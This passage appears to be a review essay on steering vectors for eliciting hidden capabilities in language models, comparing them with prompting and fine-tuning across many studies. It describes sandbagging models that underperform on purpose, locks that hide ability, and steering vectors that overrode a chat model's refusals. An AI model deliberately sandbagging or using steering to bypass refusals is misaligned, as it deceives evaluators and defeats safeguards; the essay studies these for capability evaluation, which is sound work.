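Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one steering vector for every layer of a model. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 28 layers and a width of 1,536, so this comes to 43,008 trainable numbers. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward r of 1 for an attempt that put the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Training compared each attempt with the average for the same problem:

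**a = r − mean(r)**

It then made attempts more likely when *a* was positive and less likely when *a* was negative. For comparison, the team used the same rewards to train LoRA adapters and to tune all the weights. These are the results, in percent, after training and testing on GSM8K.

| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 |
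| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 |

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the vectors achieved 94% of the score gain from full tuning. Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model already had the reasoning skills, but whether an evaluator needed vectors to find them is a separate question.

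That depends on what the 0.63% measures. It counts only correct answers inside a box. The team sampled eight answers to each of 500 problems at temperature 1.0, so the model picked each token at random according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The 0.63% is therefore about 25 correct boxed answers out of 4,000.

Others have tested the same model, with the same weights, on the same benchmark and got very different results. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, gave it a bare question-and-answer prompt, always took the most likely token, and had another language model grade the answers. It scored 51.9%. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 68.5% with four solved examples in the prompt.

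If 68.5% is the starting point, the vectors add about 5 points, LoRA adds 8 and full tuning adds 10. Four examples would have produced about 93% of the vectors' gain. The comparison is rough because Sinii and colleagues tested on a random subset of GSM8K and sampled their answers, so the 5-point difference could easily be larger or smaller. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* has no figure for Llama 3.1 8B but gives 55.3% for the older Llama 3 8B with four examples. Even that score would account for more than three quarters of Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 1.08% to 70.36%.

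The low starting score probably also affected what the vectors learned. The team sampled 64 attempts per problem when training Qwen2.5 1.5B. At a success rate of 0.63%, an average of only 0.4 attempts per problem would be rewarded, and the easiest way to raise that number is to finish with a boxed answer. Some of the training must have gone into teaching the model to do this, although the experiment doesn't separate that effect from better reasoning.

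The results on MATH, the collection of harder problems from which MATH500 is drawn, are harder to explain away. With vectors, Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 1.51% to 51.39%. The published score with four examples is 35.0%, and the bare prompt used by Venhoff and colleagues gave 39.1% on MATH500. The vectors beat the better of these prompts by about 12 points, which would matter to an evaluator who had tried only prompting. But LoRA reached 53.68%. Across the eight combinations of four models and two training sets, LoRA beat the vectors six times when the team tested on the benchmark it had trained on. Both exceptions were on the instruction-trained Llama, where the vectors led by less than 2 points. Full tuning reached only 44.48% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, less than either the vectors or LoRA, which suggests that its settings were poor. The team acknowledges that it tried only a narrow range of them.

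### The first word of the answer

A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), looked at how such vectors work. Its main model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, averaged 14.3% over six mathematics benchmarks when sampled at temperature 1.0. Vectors at every layer raised this to 42.9%, and full tuning to 43.8%. But the unmodified model scored 24.8% when it always took the most likely token, so changing that one setting gives more than a third of the vectors' gain.

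They also trained a vector at the last layer alone, which reached 29.4%. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some words more likely than others, and its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". When the researchers put "To" at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The rise was the same whether they sampled tokens or always chose the most likely one. An evaluator who always chose the most likely token and added "To" to the prompt would therefore have got about 35%, nearly three quarters of the way from 14.3% to 42.9%.

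A good opening word explains only part of the effect. A single vector at layer 14 reached 40.0%, and nobody has traced that gain to particular words. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the equivalent opening word was "Step", and it helped less. Sinii and colleagues also found that vectors sometimes work on a closely related model. When they moved vectors from an instruction-trained model to its base version, the base model gained 28% to 38% as much as it did from its own vectors, which is too little to rely on for a capability estimate.

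Instruction-trained models, like base models, can fail by not reasoning, for example when told to answer immediately. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used this to look for an internal trigger for step-by-step reasoning. They ran six instruction-trained models on GSM8K training problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for the answer without explanation. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the first generated token into features, then picked the features whose strength differed most between the two prompts. They tried these one at a time, kept the ones that helped, and boosted them during the test at the first generated token only. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

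| Model | Answer only | Answer only, steered | Step by step | Step by step, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

As interpretability research, this is impressive. Boosting one feature for one token overrides an explicit instruction not to reason, and boosting random features on Llama 3.1 8B gave only 26.1%. The mechanism also looks familiar. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols, as if the model were about to answer immediately, whereas with steering the most likely first token was "Let".

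As in the CLAS experiments, the baseline is a prompt that no evaluator would use, so steering should be compared with the third column. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did better than steering alone on five of the six models, by 22 points on Gemma 3 12B. Adding steering to that request gained almost 5 points on two models and less than 2 on the rest. He et al. suggest that the feature switches the model into a reasoning mode and has little effect once the model is in that mode. In their data, the feature's strength had no clear relationship with whether an answer was right.

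The one large exception is a logic task about the order of three objects, where steering raised Gemma 3 4B from 50.0% to 80.8% with the step-by-step prompt. That prompt had done worse than the answer-only one, which scored 59.6%, so an evaluator would have suspected the prompt before looking for hidden ability. Some of the step-by-step scores may also be too low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens with hardly any variation, which suggests that a length limit cut most of them off. A reasoning-trained model whose answers averaged over 3,500 tokens scored 42.9% on GPQA when asked to reason and 41.4% when steered.

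An evaluator who tried a contrastive vector, the more common method, instead of sparse autoencoders could have missed the effect. A vector computed from the two prompts brought Llama 3.1 8B to 68.4%, but it had no effect on Qwen3 4B and raised Gemma 3 4B only from 8.4% to 16.2%. A null result from one steering method is therefore weak evidence that steering has no effect on a model.

### Beyond the opening

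Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the effect of an opening word on harder problems, the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Qwen3 4B Base solved 10.0% of them on an average attempt, and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

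To find the rest, the researchers ran the two models side by side. Wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and the base model wrote everything else. Only about 4% of the tokens were borrowed, but the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The answers also became nearly twice as long, because each borrowed token changes what the base model writes afterwards. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, again starting with "Alright", the score was 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens.

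So the base model could write almost all of a successful solution, but it needed help at a few decisions. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether steering vectors could provide that help. They built a hybrid of a thinking model (their term for a model trained to reason at length) and its base model as follows.

1. Let the thinking model write out its reasoning on about 12,000 exam questions. Average its activations over each sentence, and use a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the 430,000 sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For one model these included listing the given data and carrying out a calculation.
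2. Take the thinking model's solutions to about 9,800 questions and run the base model over them. Mark every point where the base model would have chosen a different next token, and label it with the kind of step that the thinking model was taking.
3. For each kind of step c, train a vector v(c) in the base model, about 37% of the way through its layers. Train a small network at the same time to set the strength a. The aim is to make the base model choose the thinking model's token at the marked points.
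4. To answer a new question, run both models together. Where they agree on the next token, keep it. Where they disagree, read off the kind of step from the thinking model's activations and steer the base model with the matching vector:

**h becomes h + a(h, c)·v(c)**

The researchers tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 problems from MATH. Four of the thinking models came from reinforcement learning on a base model. For these, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Another four were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrid recovered 11% of the gap for distillation, which matches the average of their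 detailed results if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%.

The recovery depends on which vectors are applied. On two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, applying the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the model perform worse than it did without steering. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

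### Four examples again

In this experiment, Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare prompt with no solved examples, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors rather than the prompt. That suits their purpose, but an evaluator wants the prompt to help as much as possible. Only the thinking models were instructed to reason step by step, so part of the gap may come from the difference in prompts.

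The published GSM8K scores with four examples show how much this matters. The base models in the table are all from the Qwen2.5 family, and the thinking models are the four trained by reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Bare prompt | Four examples | Hybrid | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.0 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 47.0 |
| 1.5B | 51.9 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| 7B | 71.5 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
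| 32B | 69.5 | 92.9 | 95.5 | 97.2 |

A prompt with four examples closes about 74% of the gap on average, and the hybrid closes 84%. This margin is uncertain because the scoring methods probably differ a little. Even so, an evaluator using only that prompt would have come close to the hybrid's score without a second model or any training.

On MATH500, by contrast, the bare-prompt scores are higher than the published four-example scores on MATH for all four base models. The 7B model, for instance, scored 63.9% on MATH500 with the bare prompt and 49.8% on MATH with four examples. The grading or the choice of problems may explain this, but either way the examples can't account for the hybrid's gains on MATH500, such as the rise from 61.1% to 81.8% on the 32B model. A better prompt might account for some of the gains, but Venhoff and colleagues didn't run the obvious check of giving the base model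 the same step-by-step instruction as the thinking model.

The four-example scores are also a reason to doubt the usual reading of the 11%. Qwen2.5 32B scored 69.4% on GSM8K with the bare prompt. Steering it with vectors derived from its distilled version raised that to 78.4%, closing 32% of the gap to the distilled model's 97.6%. With four examples, the same base model scored 92.9%, so it could already solve most of these problems, but the vectors failed to bring out that ability. An evaluator who treated the steered score as an estimate of ability would have underestimated it by 14.5 points.

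Venhoff and colleagues say the weak result for distilled models could reflect the limits of their vectors. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers trained one fixed vector per layer to make a student model imitate a teacher. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks when the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning, but did much worse with other kinds of teacher. Full tuning, LoRA and vectors performed about equally well when teacher and student were similar, but full tuning did best and vectors did worst when the two models were very different. The researchers think the student then needs a different correction for each input, which a fixed vector can't provide. Most of the students had already had reasoning or instruction training, so this isn't direct evidence about base models.

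Sometimes the base model also lacks the ability. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generation models, found that steering vectors recovered the gains from reinforcement learning but fell short of fine-tuning when it taught the base model a subject it couldn't draw. A vector can therefore fail because the model lacks the ability or because the vector is too simple, and an evaluator can't tell which without also trying a better prompt or fine-tuning.

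### Testing the trained model, or predicting it

An evaluator can object that the hybrid is useless for measuring what a model can do. It needs the thinking model to produce the training solutions and again at every token when generating answers. Anyone who has the thinking model can test it directly, and will nearly always get a higher score. The only exception in the published results is the smallest pair of models, where the hybrid scored 39.2% on the extra MATH problems and the thinking model scored 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues' token-borrowing experiment has the same drawback, and they present it as a diagnostic rather than a practical way to generate answers.

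An evaluator may have to judge what other people could turn a new base model into if its weights are published, before any thinking model has been trained from it. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, then the base model's behaviour contains a good deal of information about the result. Venhoff's method can't extract that information in advance, because it needs the finished thinking model, but it does give evaluators a reason to expect that the information is there.

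Drawing many answers to each question is a simple way to look for ability that a base model's average score misses. Qwen3 4B Base solved 10% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but in 16 attempts it solved 30% of them at least once. After reinforcement learning, the average attempt solved 19%. The 30% overestimated that result but correctly indicated that the model had a lot of room to improve. This method requires a way to check the answers but no access to the weights. An evaluator with the weights could train steering vectors with rewards, as Sinii and colleagues did, without needing a thinking model. But the same set-up can train a LoRA, which usually scored a little higher.

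Forecasts of this kind apply only to reinforcement learning, but someone who downloads a base model can instead train it on a stronger model's solutions. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 66.5% on MATH500 with the bare prompt, and the hybrid scored 68.1%. The distilled version scored 93.4%, although the hybrid's small gain might have suggested that the model had little room to improve. To find out how far a published base model could improve, an evaluator would have to fine-tune it on good solutions. Nearly all the evidence that steering can predict anything comes from mathematics, where good solutions are easy to find and check.

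## What can steering do when a task has no training data?

Fine-tuning on good solutions can reveal how far a model could improve, but good solutions are scarce for many tasks evaluators care about, such as breaking into a power company's network. If a steering vector could replace those solutions, evaluators would have a strong reason to use one.

An evaluator with "no training data" may have thousands of questions without answers, ten worked examples, or only a description of the task. In every case they need a way to score the model's attempts, because no method can estimate capability without one. Scoring is often enough for reinforcement learning too, for example when a script can check whether an exploit worked. Missing answers are a bigger problem when scoring is expensive, for instance when an expert has to read every attempt and can mark a test set but not a training set.

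### Questions without answers

Prompting needs only an instruction here. Fine-tuning needs labels, but the model can sometimes supply them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to a base model:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
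2. Pick another question, show the model the labelled ones, and take the label it finds most likely.
3. Repair contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct.
4. Keep the new label if it raises the score **U = α·P − I**. P adds up the log-probability of each label given all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Early in the search, also keep some labels that lower U, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
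5. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent. CCS is an older label-free method that fits a probe to the model's activations. Its scores are for the best layer.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
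| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On the first three tasks, a carefully tuned prompt without examples often did no better than guessing. On the blog task, human annotators scored about 60%. An evaluator who had only prompted the model or asked people for labels would have badly underestimated the model, and ICM recovered nearly all of that shortfall without labeled answers. CCS reads activations instead of changing them, so its poor results don't directly test steering, but they do show that working with activations doesn't by itself make up for missing labels.

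ICM has limits that matter for capability evaluation. Its four tasks were all classification tasks, and it used 2,048 to 2,560 unlabelled questions on the first three. For open-ended work, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a judge, then used that judge to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained on human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code, where an evaluator would most want the method to work.

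ICM also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It performed no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Picking labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model amounts to preferring the explanation that is simplest under that model, which works when the model's prior matches the task well. So when ICM fails, the model might lack the ability, or it might only have inferred a different task. A sentence of instruction could fix the second problem if the evaluator can describe the task.

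### Vectors made from instructions

Evaluators can make contrastive vectors without answers to the task by contrasting instructions, such as "reason step by step" and "answer immediately". *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) tested vectors for step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, MMLU and two other exam-style benchmarks. But an evaluator who can write the instruction can also put it in the prompt, and in He and colleagues' experiments, asking for step-by-step reasoning did better than a contrastive vector made in this way.

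Steering can help more when the model resists the instruction. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains a steering method from two words, "honest" and "dishonest", inserted into templates to make 800 pairs of prompts, without labels for which answers are better. The method is trained to push the activations one way when set to +1 and the opposite way at −1, while keeping the text coherent. The change rotates and rescales directions within the weight matrices, so it is closer to a reversible LoRA than to adding a vector.

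Clark tested AntiPaSTO on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. His score rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises other flips. On Gemma 3 1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by another language model, 4.5 for a simple prompt, and 0 for an ordinary contrastive vector. On OLMo 3 7B Think, telling the model to be honest or dishonest shifted its answers in the same direction, while the two steering settings shifted them in opposite directions.

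These results are about which answer a model prefers, not what it can do. On Gemma 3 1B, steering flipped 47% of the answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13% for the simple prompt. Side effects that large would be a serious concern in a capability test. The method also needs some labels, because training doesn't determine which setting means "honest", and Clark uses a small validation set to find out. The default settings worked on models up to 4B parameters, but larger models needed more searching.

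### Searching without a target

All of these methods need someone to name the behaviour in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to remove that requirement. They take a single prompt and train a vector at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the search is for

**the v of length R that maximises the sum over tokens of ‖h′ − h‖**

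where h′ and h are the later layer's activations with and without v. No answer appears anywhere in this formula. The reasoning is that a random vector of the same length usually just rephrases the output, so a vector with an unusually large effect downstream has probably hit something that the model uses. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and an evaluator can read the output of each to see what it does.

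Their most relevant result for capability evaluation comes from Qwen 1.8B, a small base model. A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The vector made the model reason step by step, although its training did not target that behavior. A prompt with worked reasoning might have done as well.

Finding the useful vectors also takes work. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a larger chat model, using one dangerous request that the model normally refused. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal, and the write-up concentrates on four more interesting ones. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, and the other two overrode the refusal. In a related search, *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, 5 of 20 trained LoRAs corresponded to a usable steering vector. An evaluator can feasibly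 read 32 sets of outputs, but would again need labelled questions to rank them by accuracy.

Even an interesting vector can make a model look less knowledgeable. One of the fantasy vectors made the chat model interpret everything as a question about Minecraft, and the steered model then wrongly said to tame wolves with fish. When asked about wolves in Minecraft without steering, the same model correctly suggested bones. The search also failed to detect some of the subtler behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. The search seems best suited to suggesting behaviours that nobody had thought to ask for, which the evaluator can then try to reproduce with a prompt.

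### Training on a related task

An evaluator with no examples of a task can train on a similar one, using either steering or fine-tuning, and hope the improvement carries over. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches. Its steering method, Q-NeuS, multiplies the output of individual neurons instead of adding a vector. A small network takes the activations for the current question and outputs a multiplier between 1 and 1.7 for each neuron. Reinforcement learning trains this network while the model stays frozen.

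The method needs no task or subject labels at inference, but training its network used 70% of each benchmark, with correct answers and, for choosing candidate neurons, subject labels. For Qwen3 8B, the network has about 50 million parameters, so it isn't a small change to the model.

Q-NeuS improved all seven models on all three benchmarks it trained on, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it raised Qwen3 8B from 44.2% to 48.5%, while amplifying a fixed set of neurons added only 0.45 points. But fine-tuning a LoRA with reinforcement learning on the same questions reached 48.3%, 0.2 points below Q-NeuS.

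The transfer results are more relevant here. After training on MMLU-Pro alone, Q-NeuS improved Qwen3 8B by an average of 0.8 points on seven benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.4 for LoRA, and did better than LoRA on five of them. Its largest gain, 3 points on the hardest GPQA questions, amounts to about six more correct answers. Across the seven models tested, transfer was weakest on LiveBench, a mixed test that includes coding and data analysis, where Q-NeuS lowered the scores of four models. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because LiveBench's tasks are too different from the training questions. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar task would have the same problem, and neither method's results give much reason to expect a large gain.

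### One example, or twelve

Evaluators can train a steering vector on a single worked example, but it may work only for that example. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors* describes earlier work in which a trained vector made a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. A vector trained on one correct answer might therefore mostly contain that answer. The Gemini team got a gain from a single question but couldn't repeat it on the next version of the model.

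Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, avoid fitting a whole vector to a few examples by combining vectors that already exist. For reasoning tasks, they made five vectors from descriptions of personality traits, such as "organized, responsible, and disciplined" against "careless, lazy". The only thing left to learn is how much of each to use:

**h becomes h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅v₅**

Twelve labelled examples are more useful for finding five numbers than for finding thousands. An automated search tries 400 combinations of the five numbers. It rewards combinations that make correct answers more likely on questions the model got wrong, and heavily penalises those that make the model's correct answers wrong or less likely. The search needs no gradient training, but the twelve examples must be balanced between questions the model answers correctly and incorrectly. If the model rarely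 succeeds, an evaluator would need to label more than twelve to find enough that it answers correctly.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy, in percent, on the five reasoning tasks. In the code task, the model predicts what a short program returns rather than writing one.

| Task | No help | Two examples in the prompt | Contrastive vector | Steer2Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.1 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 72.3 |
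| Social reasoning | 72.3 | 52.1 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| Arithmetic | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.6 |
| Logic | 64.6 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Letter counting | 54.0 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 58.0 |

Steer2Adapt improved all 15 combinations of three models and five tasks, which is unusually consistent for a steering method. The average gain was about 2.9 points, but a 13-point gain on Llama's code task accounts for nearly a third of the total improvement.

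The prompting baseline is weak, however. The steering methods used all twelve examples, while the prompt contained at most two. The prompt also seems to have failed on Mistral 7B, where two examples gave between 49.5% and 49.7% on every reasoning task, as if the model were giving the same answer to every question. A separate baseline with a written task instruction did worse than no help on most of the reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues also didn't train a LoRA on the twelve examples. Their results are good evidence that combining vectors works better than computing one from scratch, but they don't show that steering makes the best use of twelve examples.

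### Ten solved items

Suppose an evaluator has ten solved items from a new task and separate questions for the final score. They can put the solved items in the prompt, train a LoRA on them, or compute a contrastive vector from them.

Putting the ten examples in the prompt takes minutes. The evaluator can check whether this helps by testing the model on each example with the other nine in the prompt, which uses every example without showing the model the answer it is being tested on. A base model will probably improve a lot, since four examples account for most of what steering and reinforcement learning achieved on GSM8K. An instruction-trained model could improve only a little, because a clear description of the task may already be enough. Examples can also hurt, as they did on Llama's social reasoning task, so the evaluator should run the test with and without them.

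The effect of a LoRA is harder to predict. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, a LoRA trained on ten worked completions did worse on average than a prompt that stated the task, but with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU it did much better than that prompt. The Gemini team also got a large gain from LoRA with only 16 examples. So it's worth training one even after prompting has worked. A LoRA can easily memorise ten answers, so it's best to train it with few passes over the data.

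For the contrastive vector, the evaluator needs ten wrong answers to pair with the ten right ones, and can use the model's own mistakes. The best guide to how well this might work is Han and colleagues' contrastive baseline, which used twelve examples. It improved only 5 of the 15 reasoning scores, by at most 2 points, and lowered the average by about 0.6 points. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works on average, but its effect varies between samples and is unreliable for many behaviours, so a vector that helps on the ten items may not help on the next hundred.

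Tuning makes this worse. Suppose the model gets half of such questions right, and the evaluator tries ten layers at five strengths, none of which does anything. A given setting scores 8 or more out of 10 by luck about 5.5% of the time:

**P(8 or more) = (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055**

If the 50 settings were independent, the chance that at least one scored 8 or more would be 1 − 0.945⁵⁰, or about 94%. The chance is lower because the settings are tested on the same questions, so their scores will be correlated. But the evaluator would still be quite likely to pick a useless setting and believe it had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%. Trying many learning rates for a LoRA creates the same problem, whereas the prompt has little to tune.

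Refusals are the main exception, since Hsu and colleagues' method, CLAS, overrode them far more often than LoRA did. Even there, ten examples weren't really enough, because CLAS also needs up to 200 labelled prompts, but labels are much easier to produce than solutions because the evaluator only has to recognise a harmful request. If the model tries the task and fails, an expert's time is probably better spent writing another fifty solutions than looking for a better vector.

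### Tool calls and longer tasks

Many dangerous-capability tests now give a model tools and let it work for a long time, which makes training data even scarcer. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) studied one small part of this problem, whether a model calls a tool when it needs one. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe on the activations could almost perfectly detect whether a question needed a tool, yet the model called one on only 11% of the questions that did.

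ASA steers the model once, before it starts to answer. One classifier predicts whether the question concerns code, mathematics, search or translation, and another estimates the probability that it needs a tool. If that probability is high, ASA adds a vector for that subject and a general tool-use vector. If it is low, ASA subtracts both, and otherwise it does nothing.

The full title calls the method training-free, which is true only of the language model. Wang and colleagues computed the vectors from 320 labelled examples, fitted the classifiers on more labelled data, and chose the layer, strength and confidence threshold on a validation set.

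The published rates correspond to 96 questions that needed a tool and 96 that didn't. F1 combines the share of calls that were appropriate with the share of needed calls that the model made.

| Method | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 11 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with examples | 20 | 26 | 0.28 |
| ASA | 34 | 5 | 0.50 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 56 | 44 | 0.57 |

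LoRA made more of the needed tool calls than any other method, but only about 22% of its calls had a valid format and named a permitted tool, compared with 69% for steering (ASA). The LoRA result is suspicious because fine-tuning can usually teach a model a fixed format fairly easily, so a better-trained LoRA might well change the ranking.

An evaluator could also use a simpler method than steering and write the start of the tool call into the model's answer, since a call begins with a fixed piece of text. METR classes failing to call an available tool as a spurious failure, so the evaluator may patch that step. ASA's main advantage is that it determines when to trigger a call, which matters more for a commercial product than for a test.

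Steering had no effect on the 0.5B version of the model, which made no tool calls. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can't create an ability that isn't there. But the probe worked almost perfectly on that model too, so a model's activations can indicate that a tool is needed even when the model can't use one. An evaluator shouldn't treat a readable signal in the activations as evidence of the ability.

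ASA's test ends once the model has or hasn't made a tool call, without checking whether the call led to a correct answer. Han and colleagues list long-horizon planning as an open question for their method. The multi-turn tool use in RealControlBench is closer to agent work, but steering did only slightly better than prompting on it. None of these experiments resembles a task that takes a person several hours, so they give evaluators little reason to expect steering to improve performance on such tasks.

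Long tasks may also be harder, because a side effect that hardly matters in a single answer has many more chances to cause a failure. With ASA, the share of calls that named a permitted tool fell from 96% (24 of 25) to 74% (29 of 39). If one bad call ruined a ten-call task, an agent would finish 66% of the time at 96% reliability and 5% of the time at 74%. The real damage would probably be smaller, since agents can often notice a failed call and try again.

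Tuning also takes longer. Testing 50 combinations of layer and strength on ten tasks takes 500 runs, which is quick for multiple-choice questions but adds up to 500 hours of run time when each run lasts an hour. The evaluator could tune the vector on short tasks instead, but the same settings might not suit the long ones.

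## Can steering recover ability that a model is holding back?

Most of the models discussed so far were at least attempting the task. A sandbagging model may give a wrong answer when it could give the right one, so clearer instructions or more examples might not help. Steering looks well suited to this problem because the evaluator only needs to disable whatever suppresses the existing ability. One steering method has recovered nearly all of the hidden ability in dozens of test models. But it requires a sample of the model's performance without sandbagging, which is what the evaluator is trying to find, and methods that need far fewer resources also work on some of these models.

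### Models with a known full score

Nobody knows what a model that sandbags on its own initiative would score at full effort, so researchers test elicitation methods on models that hold back on cue, such as password-locked ones. The method has to recover the full-effort score without using the password or its equivalent.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 of these models from three open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four kinds of lock:

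- A prompt lock is just an instruction to answer wrongly. Replacing it with an honest instruction gives the full score.
- A password lock comes from fine-tuning. The researchers took 240 questions and showed the model each one twice, with the password and the correct answer, then without the password and with a wrong answer.
- A reinforcement-learning lock comes from rewards. The model earns a reward for wrong answers when the prompt announces a test, and for right answers otherwise.
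- A circuit-broken lock starts as a password lock. A second round of training then pushes the activations in the middle layers away from their previous directions whenever the password is missing, which scrambles the pattern that a steering vector would use.

Password locks can be very strong. In *Activation Flow*, one password-locked Qwen2.5 7B answered 94% of a set of school science questions correctly with the password and 0% without it. Guessing would score about 25% on four-choice questions, so a score of 0% is evidence that the model knows the answers. An evaluator would notice this immediately, but a lock that imitated a weaker model's mistakes would be harder to spot.

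A method that unlocks these test models may still fail on a model that sandbags without having been set up to do so. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on a test model that is trivial to unlock shows that the lock is weak and is little evidence that the method works. It puts prompted and password-locked models in this category because prompting and further training unlock them easily.

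### Setting a coordinate

A comparison from 2025, as Le and colleagues report it, found that fine-tuning brought out hidden ability on models like these but adding steering vectors did not. In August 2026, they challenged that result with reference-grafting, which sets an activation's coordinate to its honest value. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 40 questions in both conditions, honest and sandbagging, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
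2. At each layer, compute the contrastive vector from the sandbagging runs to the honest ones and scale it to length 1. This is the direction v. Record the average honest activation's coordinate along v as the target t.
3. Choose up to five layers, one at a time. Each time, add the layer that brings the sandbagging model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones.
4. Give the model new questions in the sandbagging condition, and set the coordinate to t at the chosen layers, at every token.

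They tried this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each method recovered, averaged over three to six training runs. Zeroing means setting the coordinate to 0.

| Model | Reference-grafting | Fine-tuning | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98 | 101 | 97 |
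| Qwen2.5 14B | 98 | 100 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 101 | 101 | 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99 | 103 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 101 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 102 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 101 |

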